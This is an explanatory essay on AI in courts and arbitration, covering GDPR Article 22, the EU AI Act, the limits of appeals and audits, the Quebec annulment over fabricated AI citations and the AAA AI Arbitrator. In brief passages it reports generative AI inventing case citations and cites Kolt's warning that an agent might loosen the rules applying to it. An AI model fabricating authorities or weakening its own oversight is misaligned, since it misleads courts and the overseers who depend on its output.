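Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, is more direct. It gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has large exceptions. EU or national law can authorize automated decisions with suitable safeguards, so a country could allow software to decide small claims. Companies don't have the right, so the caterer could invoke it but an incorporated hotel could not.

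Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so much depends on how courts read that word. In 2023, in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a machine-drafted judgment that a judge signs might still fall under Article 22 if the judge nearly always accepts the draft. This would be hard to enforce, however, because data-protection authorities are not allowed to supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* also objects that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of a human review that comes after the automated decision.

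The EU's AI Act classes as high-risk any AI system meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a set of facts. Its preamble says that a human must still make the final decision. People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

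Two gaps will remain after that date. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, and the supplier of a summarizer could argue that its product qualifies, even though the summary may be all the judge reads. The judicial category also covers only tools used by courts or on their behalf. It excludes an agent that files 200 motions for a litigant, even though those motions may be why the judge uses a summarizer.

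### Is there a right to a human decision?

Scholars disagree about whether people should have a right to a human decision at all. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, tests the usual justifications and finds that none supports a general right. His critique is mostly about software that makes predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and some parts of it apply to courts more than others.

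The first consideration is accuracy. Huq argues that software often makes fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do, and that adding a human reviewer can increase the number of mistakes. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of those mistakes but also overturns 4% of the 950 correct results, which adds 38 new mistakes and brings the total to 58. Huq cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk score made the predictions less accurate. After the Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places.

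This is good evidence that human review isn't automatically an improvement, but weaker evidence about contested lawsuits. Researchers can check a prediction against whether the person reoffended, but they have no such record of whether the caterer and the hotel had an oral agreement. The sentencing figures show disagreement, and Huq concedes in a footnote that disparity alone doesn't prove a system is flawed.

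People may also want a human to hear them. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. She got help only because one conscientious official looked into her case. Huq argues that a right to human review would also help some people whose claims the software had correctly rejected, so the fair comparison is between all the mistakes that each system makes. That is a reasonable way to design a benefits program, but a less satisfying answer to Taylor, who needed to give a person information that the software lacked.

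Huq points out that a rushed official who looks down on you may offend your dignity more than a machine would. A preference for human contact may also fade as people get used to the alternative. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* expects that people may one day demand AI decisions from government. It endorses Huq's suggestion that we should care about better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them. Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a system that avoids flawed training data and meets industry standards.

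In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023), Solove and Matsumi reject the premise that machines are an improvement because human judgment is flawed. They argue that this comparison leaves out the emotional and moral considerations involved in deciding about people. Huq partly agrees about courts. Many matters that now go to trial involve moral judgment or questions of cause, which Huq thought machines could not handle, so Huq's 2020 article excludes them. That was a safe technical limit at the time, but language models can now take in new facts, respond to arguments and write reasons. Both the limit and the claim that a machine can't listen therefore need a better defense than they did in 2020.

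The strongest reason for keeping human judges when agents litigate may be that they limit the use of state power, which automated decisions make cheaper. Huq treats this reason as secondary. If a court could issue default judgments at no cost, a collector with a million old debts would have good reason to seek a million judgments. Requiring a judge to consider each one limits how many people the state can order to pay. Huq accepts that such limits can be useful, but doubts that an individual right is the way to provide them, since scattered individuals are poorly placed to restrain powerful institutions. That objection has force in debt cases, where most defendants never respond and so would never claim the right. Requiring courts to have a person consider every judgment would protect these defendants without their having to ask.

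Others look for something between a right to a human and no right at all. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modeled on due process. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) concludes that Article 22 has failed to secure either accuracy or dignity, and argues that the law should protect people's agency by means other than a human in the loop. Human attention also risks becoming something people buy. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for a system in which well-off people get human representation and everyone else gets an automated approximation. A right to contest a decision could develop the same way if using it takes a lawyer, or if the person who receives the challenge has only five minutes to consider it.

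## Can appeals and judicial review catch the errors?

A litigant who loses because the judge relied on a bad summary can appeal, and the appeal court can reverse the ruling without finding out what the judge read. The limit in *Morgan* on questioning decision-makers therefore matters less on appeal. But appeal judges depend on the material the parties submit, and agents can submit much more of it than people can.

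### What a reviewing court looks at

Appeal judges work from the lower court's record, meaning the papers, exhibits and transcript, rather than holding a second trial. They mostly consider only points that a party raised in the lower court. They decide questions of law afresh but usually accept the lower court's findings of fact unless those are clearly wrong. They also let a decision stand if a mistake in it was harmless, meaning it made no difference to the result.

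Suppose the caterer loses because the judge found that her food came late, although the hotel's manager had signed a delivery note at 6:10. If she never filed the note, the appeal court won't look at it. If she filed it but never mentioned it at trial, the court will probably not let her raise it on appeal. If she relied on it at trial, but a witness swore that the manager had signed before the van was unloaded, the court will usually defer to the trial judge's decision about whether to believe the witness or the note.

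These rules save appeal judges a lot of work, but they were made for records a person could read. At two minutes a page, a panel of three judges would need about 5,000 hours to read a record of 50,000 pages. In practice, appeal judges read the briefs and the pages the briefs cite. AI may help find those pages, since an agent can search 50,000 pages for the delivery note more reliably than a tired lawyer can. It helps less with harmless error, because the judges can't tell whether a mistake mattered without knowing what else the record contains.

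The rule about raising points early gives an agent a reason to raise all of them, because one more objection takes almost no effort and might save the case on appeal. A trial judge who faces 300 objections will reject most of them in a line each, which leaves the appeal court little reasoning to review. Federal appeal courts generally limit an opening brief to 13,000 words, so an agent that argues a hundred points has 130 words for each, compared with 3,250 for a lawyer who argues four. A limit on the number of points would push the agent to choose its best ones.

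Deference to findings of fact is harder to fix. Appeal courts defer mainly because the trial judge heard the witnesses and knows the case. If the judge knew the case only from a summary written by software, the appeal court is in effect deferring to the software.

### How many errors survive

Suppose courts make N decisions, a share e of them are wrong, losers appeal a share a, and an appeal has a chance d of correcting a decision that is wrong. If losers are equally likely to appeal right and wrong decisions, the number of errors left at the end is

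N·e·(1 − a·d)

If courts make 10,000 decisions with an error rate of 5%, 500 are wrong. If losers appeal 10% of decisions, 50 wrong decisions reach the appeal court. If it corrects half of those, 475 errors stand. If every loser appeals, 250 errors stand, but the court has 10,000 appeals to decide. In both cases, the court decides 40 appeals for each error it corrects.

In practice, losing parties choose whether to appeal, so the result depends heavily on which of them do. The table uses the same 10,000 decisions and 50% chance of correction.

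| Who appeals | Appeals | Errors left | Appeals per error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of losers, at random | 1,000 | 475 | 40 |
| 300 people with wrong decisions, 700 with right ones | 1,000 | 350 | 7 |
| 10 people with wrong decisions, 990 with right ones | 1,000 | 495 | 200 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 250 | 40 |

For the same amount of work, selective appeals can correct six times as many errors as random appeals, or almost none. They can never correct a larger share of errors than d. Even if all 500 people with wrong decisions appealed and nobody else did, 250 errors would still stand.

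Losing parties are selective about appealing partly because appeals cost money. Someone who has to pay a lawyer $20,000 will first want to know that the case is good. If an agent can write the appeal for almost nothing, even a 1% chance of success is worth trying, and an appeal no longer suggests that anything went wrong. The court would also have less time for each case. If ten times as many appeals cut the chance of correction from 50% to 5%, then 475 errors would stand after 10,000 appeals, the same number as after 1,000.

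Appeal courts also make mistakes. If they wrongly reversed 2% of the correct decisions that reached them, appealing every decision would remove 250 errors and add 190.

The chance d also depends on how the appeal judges work. If they use the same summarizer as the trial judge, d could be close to zero for errors the summarizer caused, however many people appeal.

### What happened when immigration appeals sped up

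Some American agencies have decided cases quickly for decades, and federal courts have reviewed the results. According to *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, the average Social Security judge decided nearly 540 cases in 2013, and the average immigration judge resolved matters for more than 1,000 people.

Immigrants who lose before an immigration judge can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, which is part of the Justice Department, and then to a federal appeals court. The Board's intake nearly doubled from 14,233 cases in fiscal 1994 to 28,146 in fiscal 1998. In response, the Department of Justice (1999) allowed a single Board member to affirm a decision without writing an opinion if the result was correct and any errors were harmless. A second rule, in August 2002, made review by one member the norm instead of three. It also required the Board to accept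 the immigration judge's factual findings unless they were clearly erroneous, instead of deciding factual questions afresh. Affirmances without an opinion rose from 10% of the Board's decisions to over 50%, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA), though by fiscal 2005 they had fallen below 20%.

This halved the Board's backlog, from 56,000 cases in August 2002 to about 28,000 in January 2006, but many of the cases moved up to the federal courts. The Executive Office for Immigration Review's *BIA Restructuring and Streamlining Procedures* (2006) reports that the share of Board decisions that immigrants appealed to federal court rose from 5% to about 30%. The number of these appeals rose from about 125 a month to more than 1,000. The Board was also deciding more cases, but at the old rate of appeal this would have raised the number only to about 200 a month.

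The starting figure of 125 may be too low. The same document gives totals for the two busiest federal circuits, which it labels as monthly but which only make sense as yearly. On that reading, those two circuits alone had about 270 appeals a month in the year before the rule. Even from that higher starting point, their appeals nearly tripled.

The reason so many more people appealed is less clear. The agency suggests that some were challenging the new rule itself, and that once the Board stopped taking years over a case, people went to federal court to postpone deportation. People are probably also slower to accept a loss when nobody explains it. Lynch (2003), writing for a federal appeal court in Boston, noted that the Board member who turned down Marwan Albathani's asylum appeal had decided more than 50 cases that day, or about one every ten minutes. The court upheld the procedure anyway,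 as did every other circuit that considered it.

The agency also points out that federal courts continued to affirm more than 90% of the Board's decisions. But if the courts overturned just under 10% of the decisions they reviewed both before and after the Board sped up, the number overturned rose from about 12 a month to about 100. That is a rise from 0.5% to 3% of everything the Board decided. Either the faster Board made more mistakes, or it had always made them and few people had appealed.

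The same shift could happen in a court that saves time by having judges sign machine drafts. If losing parties responded as immigrants did, 10,000 decisions would produce 3,000 appeals instead of 500, and the higher court would need far more time than it has. The comparison is weakest on motive, since few people gain as much from delay as someone facing deportation. But a debtor still gains something by putting off payment, and an agent would make the appeal nearly free.

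In February 2026 the Justice Department went further, issuing an interim rule under which the Board would dismiss appeals without considering the merits unless it chose to take them. JURIST's *Justice Department's rule on immigration appeals draws due process concerns* (2026) quotes Greg Chen of AILA as saying that the federal courts "could be swamped". In March, a judge set parts of the rule aside in *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The department nevertheless published a final version with minor changes, due to take effect on December 17, according to NoticeWatch's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026).

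### The people who don't appeal

Immigration appeals also show how the outcome in the third row of the table can arise. Within the same immigration court, some judges are up to three times as likely as their colleagues to order deportation. David Hausman's *The Failure of Immigration Appeals* found that the harshest judges' orders were no more likely to be reversed than anyone else's. If appeals worked well, those judges would be reversed most often.

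This is mostly because of who appeals. Harsh judges tend to order deportation early, before the immigrant has found a lawyer or applied for permission to stay, and people without lawyers rarely appeal. Hausman told Stanford News (2015) that "harsher judges are also less patient". The Board therefore seldom sees the cases in which a hasty judge may have sent away someone with a good claim. Federal courts also never see mistakes in the immigrant's favor, because the government can't appeal from the Board.

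In ordinary courts, the closest equivalent is the debtor who never answers the complaint. A collector's agent could appeal every case it lost, while debtors who lost by default would almost never appeal. Appeals would then mostly correct errors that hurt the collector, even if errors that hurt debtors were far more common. Giving every debtor a capable agent would help, especially if the agent could recognize a wrong decision and advise against appealing a right one. That would move the system from the third row of the table toward the second.

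Even if the right people appeal, reviewers have to recognize bad decisions. Hausman's *Reviewing Administrative Review* examines nearly four million Social Security disability decisions from 2010 to 2014, in a system where the result depends more on which judge a claimant gets than on the strength of the claim. The paper tests whether claimants appeal more often against harsh judges, whether harsh judges' decisions get reversed more often, and whether judges grant more claims after a reversal. The system failed the second test because the Appeals Council, which reviews these decisions, did not on average distinguish between harsh and generous judges.

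Hausman argues that the Council cannot weigh the facts as a whole but must reverse for harmless errors. An agent that lists every technical error could therefore get many cases sent back, whether or not the claimant deserved to win.

### A review team that made no difference

Courts could also check decisions before issuing them. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over veterans' benefits, did this for years. Its roughly 90 judges decided about 50,000 cases a year, so each judge decided more than two per working day. A team of the Board's best attorneys reviewed a random sample of about 5% of draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so that the judge could fix it before the decision was issued.

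*Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2020) compared reviewed and unreviewed drafts across more than 500,000 cases. Because drafts were selected for review at random, any later difference between the two groups should have been due to the review. The reviewed cases "fared no better". Veterans appealed them just as often, and the higher court sent them back just as often.

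The Board told Congress that between 91% and 95% of its decisions were accurate. When the team found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the higher court still sent it back nearly three-fourths of the time, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019).

That last figure doesn't mean three-fourths of all decisions were wrong, because veterans probably appealed the worst ones. If they appealed one in ten, the court would have returned only about 7.5% of the decisions the team had passed, which is close to the Board's own numbers. A court can also send back a correct decision because its explanation was inadequate. The random comparison is much stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on who appealed.

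Ames and colleagues conclude that the Board used the program to satisfy Congress with an appearance of accuracy. They draw on inside knowledge as well as statistics, since David Ames had run the review office. The office counted only fairly clear errors, which kept the accuracy rate high and left most problems in place.

A court that hires people to check machine-written drafts would also be tempted to have them look only for obvious mistakes, because that is the easiest way to get a high accuracy rate to show the public. Reviewers with a broader task, such as looking for arguments that the draft ignored, might do better than the Board's attorneys did. To find out, the court would have to select drafts at random, as the Board did, and let outsiders compare the results.

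The Board of Veterans' Appeals checks a random sample of drafts each month and publishes an accuracy rate. In *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), GAO told the Board to address gaps in that process. The Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims still sends back about 80% of the Board decisions it reviews, according to *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* by CCK Law, a firm that represents veterans.

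### Arbitration, where most errors are final

In arbitration, the parties choose a private decision-maker and agree to accept the result, called the award. A court can set an award aside only on a few grounds. In Quebec, whose list is similar to those elsewhere, the grounds are roughly that the arbitration agreement was invalid, that the arbitrator was wrongly appointed or did not follow the agreed procedure, that a party had no notice or no chance to present its case, that the award went beyond what the parties had agreed to arbitrate, or that it conflicts with public policy. Errors of law or fact are not grounds, so d is close to zero for ordinary mistakes.

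The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) shows how these grounds can apply to an arbitrator's use of AI. A care home operator wanted about $1.2 million from a public health authority for beds it had kept available. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim in August 2025 because the operator had missed a 90-day deadline to give notice of the dispute. Justice Martin Sheehan annulled the award on April 22, 2026. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported annulment of an award over AI-generated reasoning.

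Sheehan could tell because someone had looked up the citations. The award relied on an article that nobody could find and on three nonexistent court decisions, whose reference numbers belonged to unrelated cases. The arbitrator also cited another arbitration award, which Quebec's legal information service confirmed did not exist. Its reference resembled that of a real case, but that case concerned a deadline in the Labor Code and did not support the arbitrator's point either. The health authority argued that the court needed an expert to establish that AI was involved. Sheehan disagreed, because a civil court needs only to find that a fact is more likely true than not.

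Careless citations alone would not have been enough, but these were the only authorities supporting the arbitrator's own reasoning. All the others appeared in his summaries of the parties' arguments. Sheehan inferred from this that the arbitrator had handed over his decision-making authority and had not checked the result. The parties had picked him from a list of ten and were entitled to have him decide, so he had not followed the agreed procedure.

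The inference is reasonable but not certain. An arbitrator could decide a case personally, ask a chatbot for authorities to support the conclusion, and never check them, which would be bad work but not delegation. Sheehan partly addressed this possibility by reasoning that checking the authorities might have made the arbitrator reconsider. Under the judgment, an award may also survive if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important issue.

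The arbitrator's conclusion may have been right. Sheehan rejected the operator's other argument, that the deadline was unlawful, noting that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar one. Sheehan added that a legal error would not have been grounds to annul the award anyway. A court can therefore annul a defensible award because its citations are fake, yet leave a wrong award in place if its citations are real.

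An arbitrator who let software decide the whole case but checked its citations would leave none of this evidence. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could tell in such a case. The guidelines that Quebec's courts adopted for their own judges in September 2026 face the same difficulty. *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (Saint-Arnaud, 2026) reports that they allow AI to help with some tasks but not to replace a judge's reasoning.

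Courts in other countries could follow the ruling. The law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that the Quebec ground resembles one in the New York Convention, the treaty under which most countries enforce foreign awards. But the argument depends on the parties having chosen a human arbitrator. If they knowingly sign up for an AI arbitration service, they have agreed to a decision by software.

### Random audits of decisions

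Appeals can catch errors only in cases that somebody appeals, so a court could also pick finished decisions at random and have someone decide them again from the full file. Hausman proposes that the Board of Immigration Appeals hear a random sample in addition to the cases that immigrants bring. Random selection helps most where the wrong people appeal or nobody does. It would help much less in the Social Security system, where the reviewers themselves could not identify the bad decisions.

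A court can use audits to estimate its error rate, which it can't do from appeals, but audits are a poor way to correct unrelated errors one at a time. In the example with 10,000 decisions, an audit of 300 would include about 15 wrong ones. If the auditors caught all 15, the court would learn that its error rate was probably between 3% and 8%, but another 485 errors would remain. Debt cases take about 44 minutes of a judge's time each, so auditing 300 of them would take about 220 hours, or five and a half weeks of one judge's work, and nobody could audit 300 disputes with 50,000 pages each.

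Audits become much more useful when the errors come from software, because software tends to repeat them. Suppose the court's system caused 200 of the 500 errors by treating debts as valid when they were too old to collect. A random sample of 300 cases would include about six of these errors. Even if the auditors recognized only half of them, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The court could then search all 10,000 files for old debts and find the other cases. Appeals could expose the same flaw, but only if some of those 200 debtors appealed.

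The veterans' study suggests that such an audit should be done by people who don't work for the court and who reach their own decision before seeing the original one. They should count every case in which a full reading leads them to a different result, not just the clear mistakes. Otherwise the audit will probably produce another unreliable figure like the 94% accuracy rate.

Correcting the errors an audit finds is also a legal problem. American courts normally reopen a final judgment only when a party asks, and the debtors in this example never answered the original lawsuit. If the court writes to all 200, many will ignore that letter too. It would be more effective to suspend those judgments until the collector shows that each debt was recent enough to sue over. Courts would probably need a new rule to do this.

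## Should machines decide some cases, and which already do?

Software tends to repeat its mistakes, so an audit that finds one can lead a court to many more like it. Some writers see this as a reason to let software decide cases instead of only preparing them for a judge. Their proposals differ mainly in who can still get a decision from a person.

| Proposal | Who gets a machine's decision | How to get a person's instead |
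|---|---|---|
| By consent | Parties who both choose it | Refuse |
| Small or documentary claims | Everyone with a claim of that kind | Bring a different kind of claim |
| Machine first, human appeal | Everyone, at first | Lose, then appeal |
| Machine judging in general | Everyone | None |

Letting software decide cases first, with a right of appeal to a human judge, saves judges time only if most losers accept the software's decision. If software decides 10,000 cases and 5% of the losers appeal, judges decide only 500. If AI agents make appeals nearly free, most losers might appeal, and judges would save very little time.

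Before a machine gets a case, someone has to decide whether the documents can answer the disputed question. This is a better test than whether the claim relies only on documents. Such a claim doesn't require anyone to assess a witness, but the parties can still disagree about what happened. For example, they might disagree about whether a hotel's manager signed a caterer's delivery note before anyone unloaded the van, and the note doesn't show that.

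Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* reports that Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who now heads the American Arbitration Association (AAA), wants criminal cases and citizens' cases against the government to stay "in courthouses and in public". That would rule out machine decisions in benefits and immigration cases, where others see the most to gain.

### Judging a machine by its opinions

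In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh argues for machine judging in general. He proposes a contest in which a program and several people write opinions, and expert evaluators rate them without knowing which came from the program. If the program regularly wins, and its developers can protect it from hacking, Volokh would let it judge real cases. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, quotes his conclusion that "we should in principle accept it as a judge".

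On this view, it doesn't matter whether the program understands anything. Nobody can observe a human judge's thinking either, so lawyers assess judges largely by the reasons they write. Volokh evaluates an opinion by whether it persuades rather than whether it is correct, because experts often disagree about the correct result in a hard case.

The test is fair to machines but too easy to pass, because an evaluator can find an opinion persuasive without knowing that it ignores a delivery note on page 31 of the case file. To catch such omissions, evaluators would have to study the whole file first, which would make the test slow and expensive.

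A contest also measures typical performance, so it can miss the weak spots that litigants look for. Suppose a program writes excellent opinions in 99% of cases and fails badly in the other 1%. A contest of 100 cases has about a 37% chance of including none of those failures. Once the program decides real cases, an agent that finds the weakness can try to frame its cases to exploit it.

### How machine judging could change what people expect

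In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman worry more that machines would change our standards of justice than that they would fail to meet the present ones. They distinguish "equitable justice", which leaves room for discretion in individual cases, from "codified justice", which applies the same rules to everyone in the same way. Machines make codified justice cheaper and more consistent, so people may come to value consistency more and mercy less.

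They describe four dangers. The law could become too complicated for people to understand. Courts could favor whatever they can record as data. People could lose faith in human judges once they see how inconsistent those judges are. The public could stop taking part in a system that runs without them.

Suppose a landlord has accepted late rent for years and then sues to evict a tenant who is four days late. A human judge might think the landlord had led the tenant to rely on being allowed to pay late. The programs of 2019 would have had trouble taking that into account, but a current language model can. The danger now comes more from the people who run the system, who will be tempted to tune it for consistency because they can easily measure whether it treats two late payments alike, but not whether it was right to excuse one of them.

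In some disputes, codified justice was in place long before AI, so having a machine apply the rules would change the values involved very little. European law, for example, already compensates passengers for long flight delays on a fixed scale, however much a delay upset their plans.

### One system or a thousand officials?

The strongest recent argument for machine decisions is that they would make errors easier to measure and correct in government agencies, which already decide huge numbers of similar claims. In an agency with 1,000 officials, each official decides cases somewhat differently. To estimate each official's error rate to within a few percentage points, auditors would have to decide about 300 of that official's cases again, or 300,000 in all. If one system made every decision, 300 cases would give a similar estimate for the whole agency, although checking particular groups of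 claimants would take more. The agency could then correct a flaw once instead of retraining 1,000 people, some of whom might not change.

Caputo points out that an agency using AI can often reuse one evaluation across many decisions, so the cost of oversight can grow more slowly than the number of decisions. More speculatively, Caputo suggests that research on how AI models work may eventually let overseers verify a machine's reasoning in ways they can't verify a human official's.

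Central control also means one bad update can change thousands of decisions overnight. Caputo therefore proposes a "material-model-change trigger", a rule for deciding when a software update amounts to a change in the law the software applies. For example, if an update made a benefits system give less weight to late medical reports, the agency might have to announce the change and invite objections, as it would for a new regulation.

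The Supreme Court has also limited which cases agencies can decide, whether they use people or software, and however good the software is. Its 2024 decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy* moved certain civil-penalty cases from agencies to courts and juries.

Centralization is risky mainly because, as Kolt points out, a few companies make the leading AI models. An agent that drafts legislation and another that writes judicial opinions may therefore share the same underlying model, with the same values and mistakes. Human officials and law clerks make mistakes more independently of each other. An agency could reduce this risk by running two unrelated models and having a person review their disagreements, though it would still miss errors that both models make.

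### What "Superintelligence and Law" expects

Kolt expects future agents that outperform people at most intellectual work to take on three legal roles. They will obey or break the law, use it (for instance, by suing a company that sold them data and never delivered it), and make, interpret and enforce it. Agents can't sue in their own names today because they are not legal persons, but Kolt notes that websites already let them hire humans to do things for them.

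AI agents could produce law faster than people can learn it. Suppose a machine court decided 10,000 cases a day and wrote ten pages about each. At two minutes a page, reading one day's opinions would take over 3,300 hours. If those opinions counted as precedent, a human lawyer would have to rely on software to find out what the law was. Courts could avoid much of this problem by not treating machine decisions as precedent.

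Kolt also warns that an agent with influence over the rules that apply to it might make them more lenient, and that machines could enforce every minor rule perfectly, leaving no room for protest or reform. These are predictions about systems that don't yet exist, and Kolt openly mixes description with speculation. Early examples of AI in lawmaking are more modest. A Brazilian city used AI to draft a law in 2023, and the United Arab Emirates has said it plans to do so nationally.

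### How the AAA's AI arbitrator works

The best-documented system that drafts whole decisions for the parties' own dispute is private. In November 2025 the AAA opened its AI Arbitrator to construction disputes between two parties who rely only on documents, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Feiner reports that it runs on OpenAI's models, and the AAA trained it on past construction awards. A case goes through these steps under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026):

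1. The claimant describes the dispute online and pays $2,500. The other side has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the claimant gets the money back, and the case moves to ordinary arbitration if the contract provides for it.
2. The claimant files its arguments and evidence, the other side responds, and the claimant replies. Each has ten business days.
3. The AI summarizes the claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties can correct the summaries.
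4. The AI picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's list. A party can object for reasons such as bias.
5. The AI identifies the key issues and analyzes each one. The arbitrator can edit the issues and comment on the analysis.
6. The AI drafts the award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any of it, and then signs it.

Letting the parties correct the summaries improves on a judge's private summary. If the AI left out the delivery note, the caterer could say so before anyone decided her case. But according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award. The AI could therefore leave out the note at a later step without her knowing. The AAA could show both sides the draft and give them a few days to object.

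How much the arbitrator reads is less clear. The AAA says a human always decides the outcome, but under its rules the parties agree to let the AI make "a preliminary decision". Feiner describes arbitrators receiving neatly packaged summaries instead of perhaps hundreds of pages. The rules require diligence but don't expressly require the arbitrator to read every exhibit. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

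The price also limits how much the arbitrator can realistically read. The $2,500 covers both the AAA's fees and the arbitrator's pay. Even if all of it went to the arbitrator, at the $500 an hour estimated earlier for a judge, it would pay for five hours, enough to read 150 pages and do nothing else. That may be plenty for a simple construction dispute, but an agent could easily file more. The rules restrict the number of submissions but set no page limit.

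### Few cases, ambitious plans

As of March 2026, the AI Arbitrator had issued no awards, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The AAA's website gives figures for time and cost savings but not for the number of cases.

The claimed savings should therefore be treated with some caution. The AAA advertises decisions that are 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper. It published the same figures before the launch, in the October 2025 *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, as results of "early testing." It has also projected that cases will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a much larger reduction of about 40–50%. But a case would take at least nine weeks if the parties used all the time the rules allow, so this projection must either assume that they file early or start counting later.

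Some of the saving may come from the procedure and not the AI. Each side gets only one or two submissions, and there are no hearings or disputes about discovery. To find out what the AI adds, the AAA could assign similar cases at random to human arbitrators working alone under the same rules.

The AAA still plans to expand its use of AI. Dechert reported that the tool would cover other, unspecified kinds of dispute later in 2026, and that a Resolution Simulator for commercial and construction disputes would be available in June. The simulator uses one party's papers to predict how an arbitrator might decide. Law360's *AAA Launches New Group To Navigate AI In Arbitration* reports that the AAA also started a group of AI "ambassadors" in the fall to study new problems.

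The simulator could help people settle, but it uses the same AI reasoning as the arbitrator. In a dispute between agents, either one could therefore submit hundreds of versions of its argument and keep the one with the best predicted result. The AAA could limit the number of attempts or use a different model for the real decision. An arbitrator who reads the evidence provides another check.

A California bill restricting such tools became law on September 30, 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). It bars arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI and requires them to take full responsibility for their awards, according to the summary in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). The AAA opposed the bill, as an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows.

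Reed Smith (2026) wrote that an early version of the bill would have kept the AI Arbitrator out of California arbitrations. Lawmakers later amended the bill, so the effect of the final law probably depends on whether a court treats the human arbitrator's review as the arbitrator's own decision. An arbitrator who rewrites the analysis would have a good argument that the decision is theirs, and a stronger one than an arbitrator who approves 50 drafts in a row without changes.

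### The Emirates, Estonia and China

Abu Dhabi's Judicial Department is building an AI system for judges. It expected to start the first phase in September 2026 and introduce the rest over 18 months, with AI working "under full human supervision and validation", according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi to launch world’s first AI judicial platform in September 2026* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer gives July 28 as the launch date, but that seems to be the date of the announcement, when officials were still discussing the work plan.

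The platform will analyze case files, find laws and precedents, help draft documents and make recommendations to judges, who will formally still make the decisions. But the published descriptions don't specify what a judge must read before accepting a recommendation, so "full human supervision" could mean anything from studying the file to clicking a button.

In 2025, the federal justice ministry went further in a demonstration at GITEX, a technology fair in Dubai. *No papers, no documents, no lawyers* (Rasheed, 2025) describes a "court of the future" in which visitors played litigants and could hire either a human or a virtual lawyer. The virtual lawyer would gather evidence, write the legal papers and argue in court. Software would also draft a judgment, which the judge could edit or replace. If both litigants chose the virtual lawyer, a human might not engage with the case until software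 had argued it and proposed the result. This was a simulation, and no real case went through it.

Estonia's "robot judge" never existed. In 2019 Wired reported that the justice ministry had asked the government's chief data officer to design an AI judge for contract disputes under €7,000. Others repeated the story, sometimes as if the system were already running. In 2022 the ministry denied ever having such a project, or even the ambition. It was only looking for ways to automate procedural steps.

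China has automated more than any of these, although its human judges remain formally in charge. Its internet courts in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou hear online disputes, such as those over purchases, small loans and copyright. The parties file papers, submit evidence and attend hearings online. Software handles much of the routine work, including checking electronic evidence, transcribing hearings and drafting documents for standard cases.

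In China's wider court system, software finds similar past cases and drafts judgments from them, and some local courts offer what they call "robojudges", according to Ferrari and colleagues. In criminal cases, a tool called the 206 System checks evidence and proposes a range of sentences, according to HSF Kramer. The Supreme People's Court stated in 2022 that AI may assist judges but not decide in their place, so the name "robojudge" overstates what national policy allows. As elsewhere, a judge must sign the judgment, but the rule does not determine how carefully the judge checks it.

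### Do machine litigants require machine judges?

The main argument for letting machines decide cases is that people can't keep up with AI agents. That is true if nobody limits the filings, but it doesn't by itself justify handing over the decision, because a machine can read 50,000 pages and direct a judge to the parts that matter without deciding who wins. Supporters would have to show that even the work left for the judge would be too expensive.

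The table compares the cost of a judge's time with the amount in dispute, using the earlier estimates of $500 an hour and two minutes a page.

| Dispute | Amount | Judge's time | Cost | Share of amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight delay, after a test case | $500 | 5 minutes | $42 | 8% |
| Consumer debt | $2,000 | 44 minutes | $367 | 18% |
| The banquet, 80 pages | $9,000 | 2 hours 40 minutes | $1,333 | 15% |
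| Business dispute, 50,000 pages | $100,000 | 1,667 hours | $833,000 | 833% |
| Patent dispute, 50,000 pages | $100 million | 1,667 hours | $833,000 | 0.8% |

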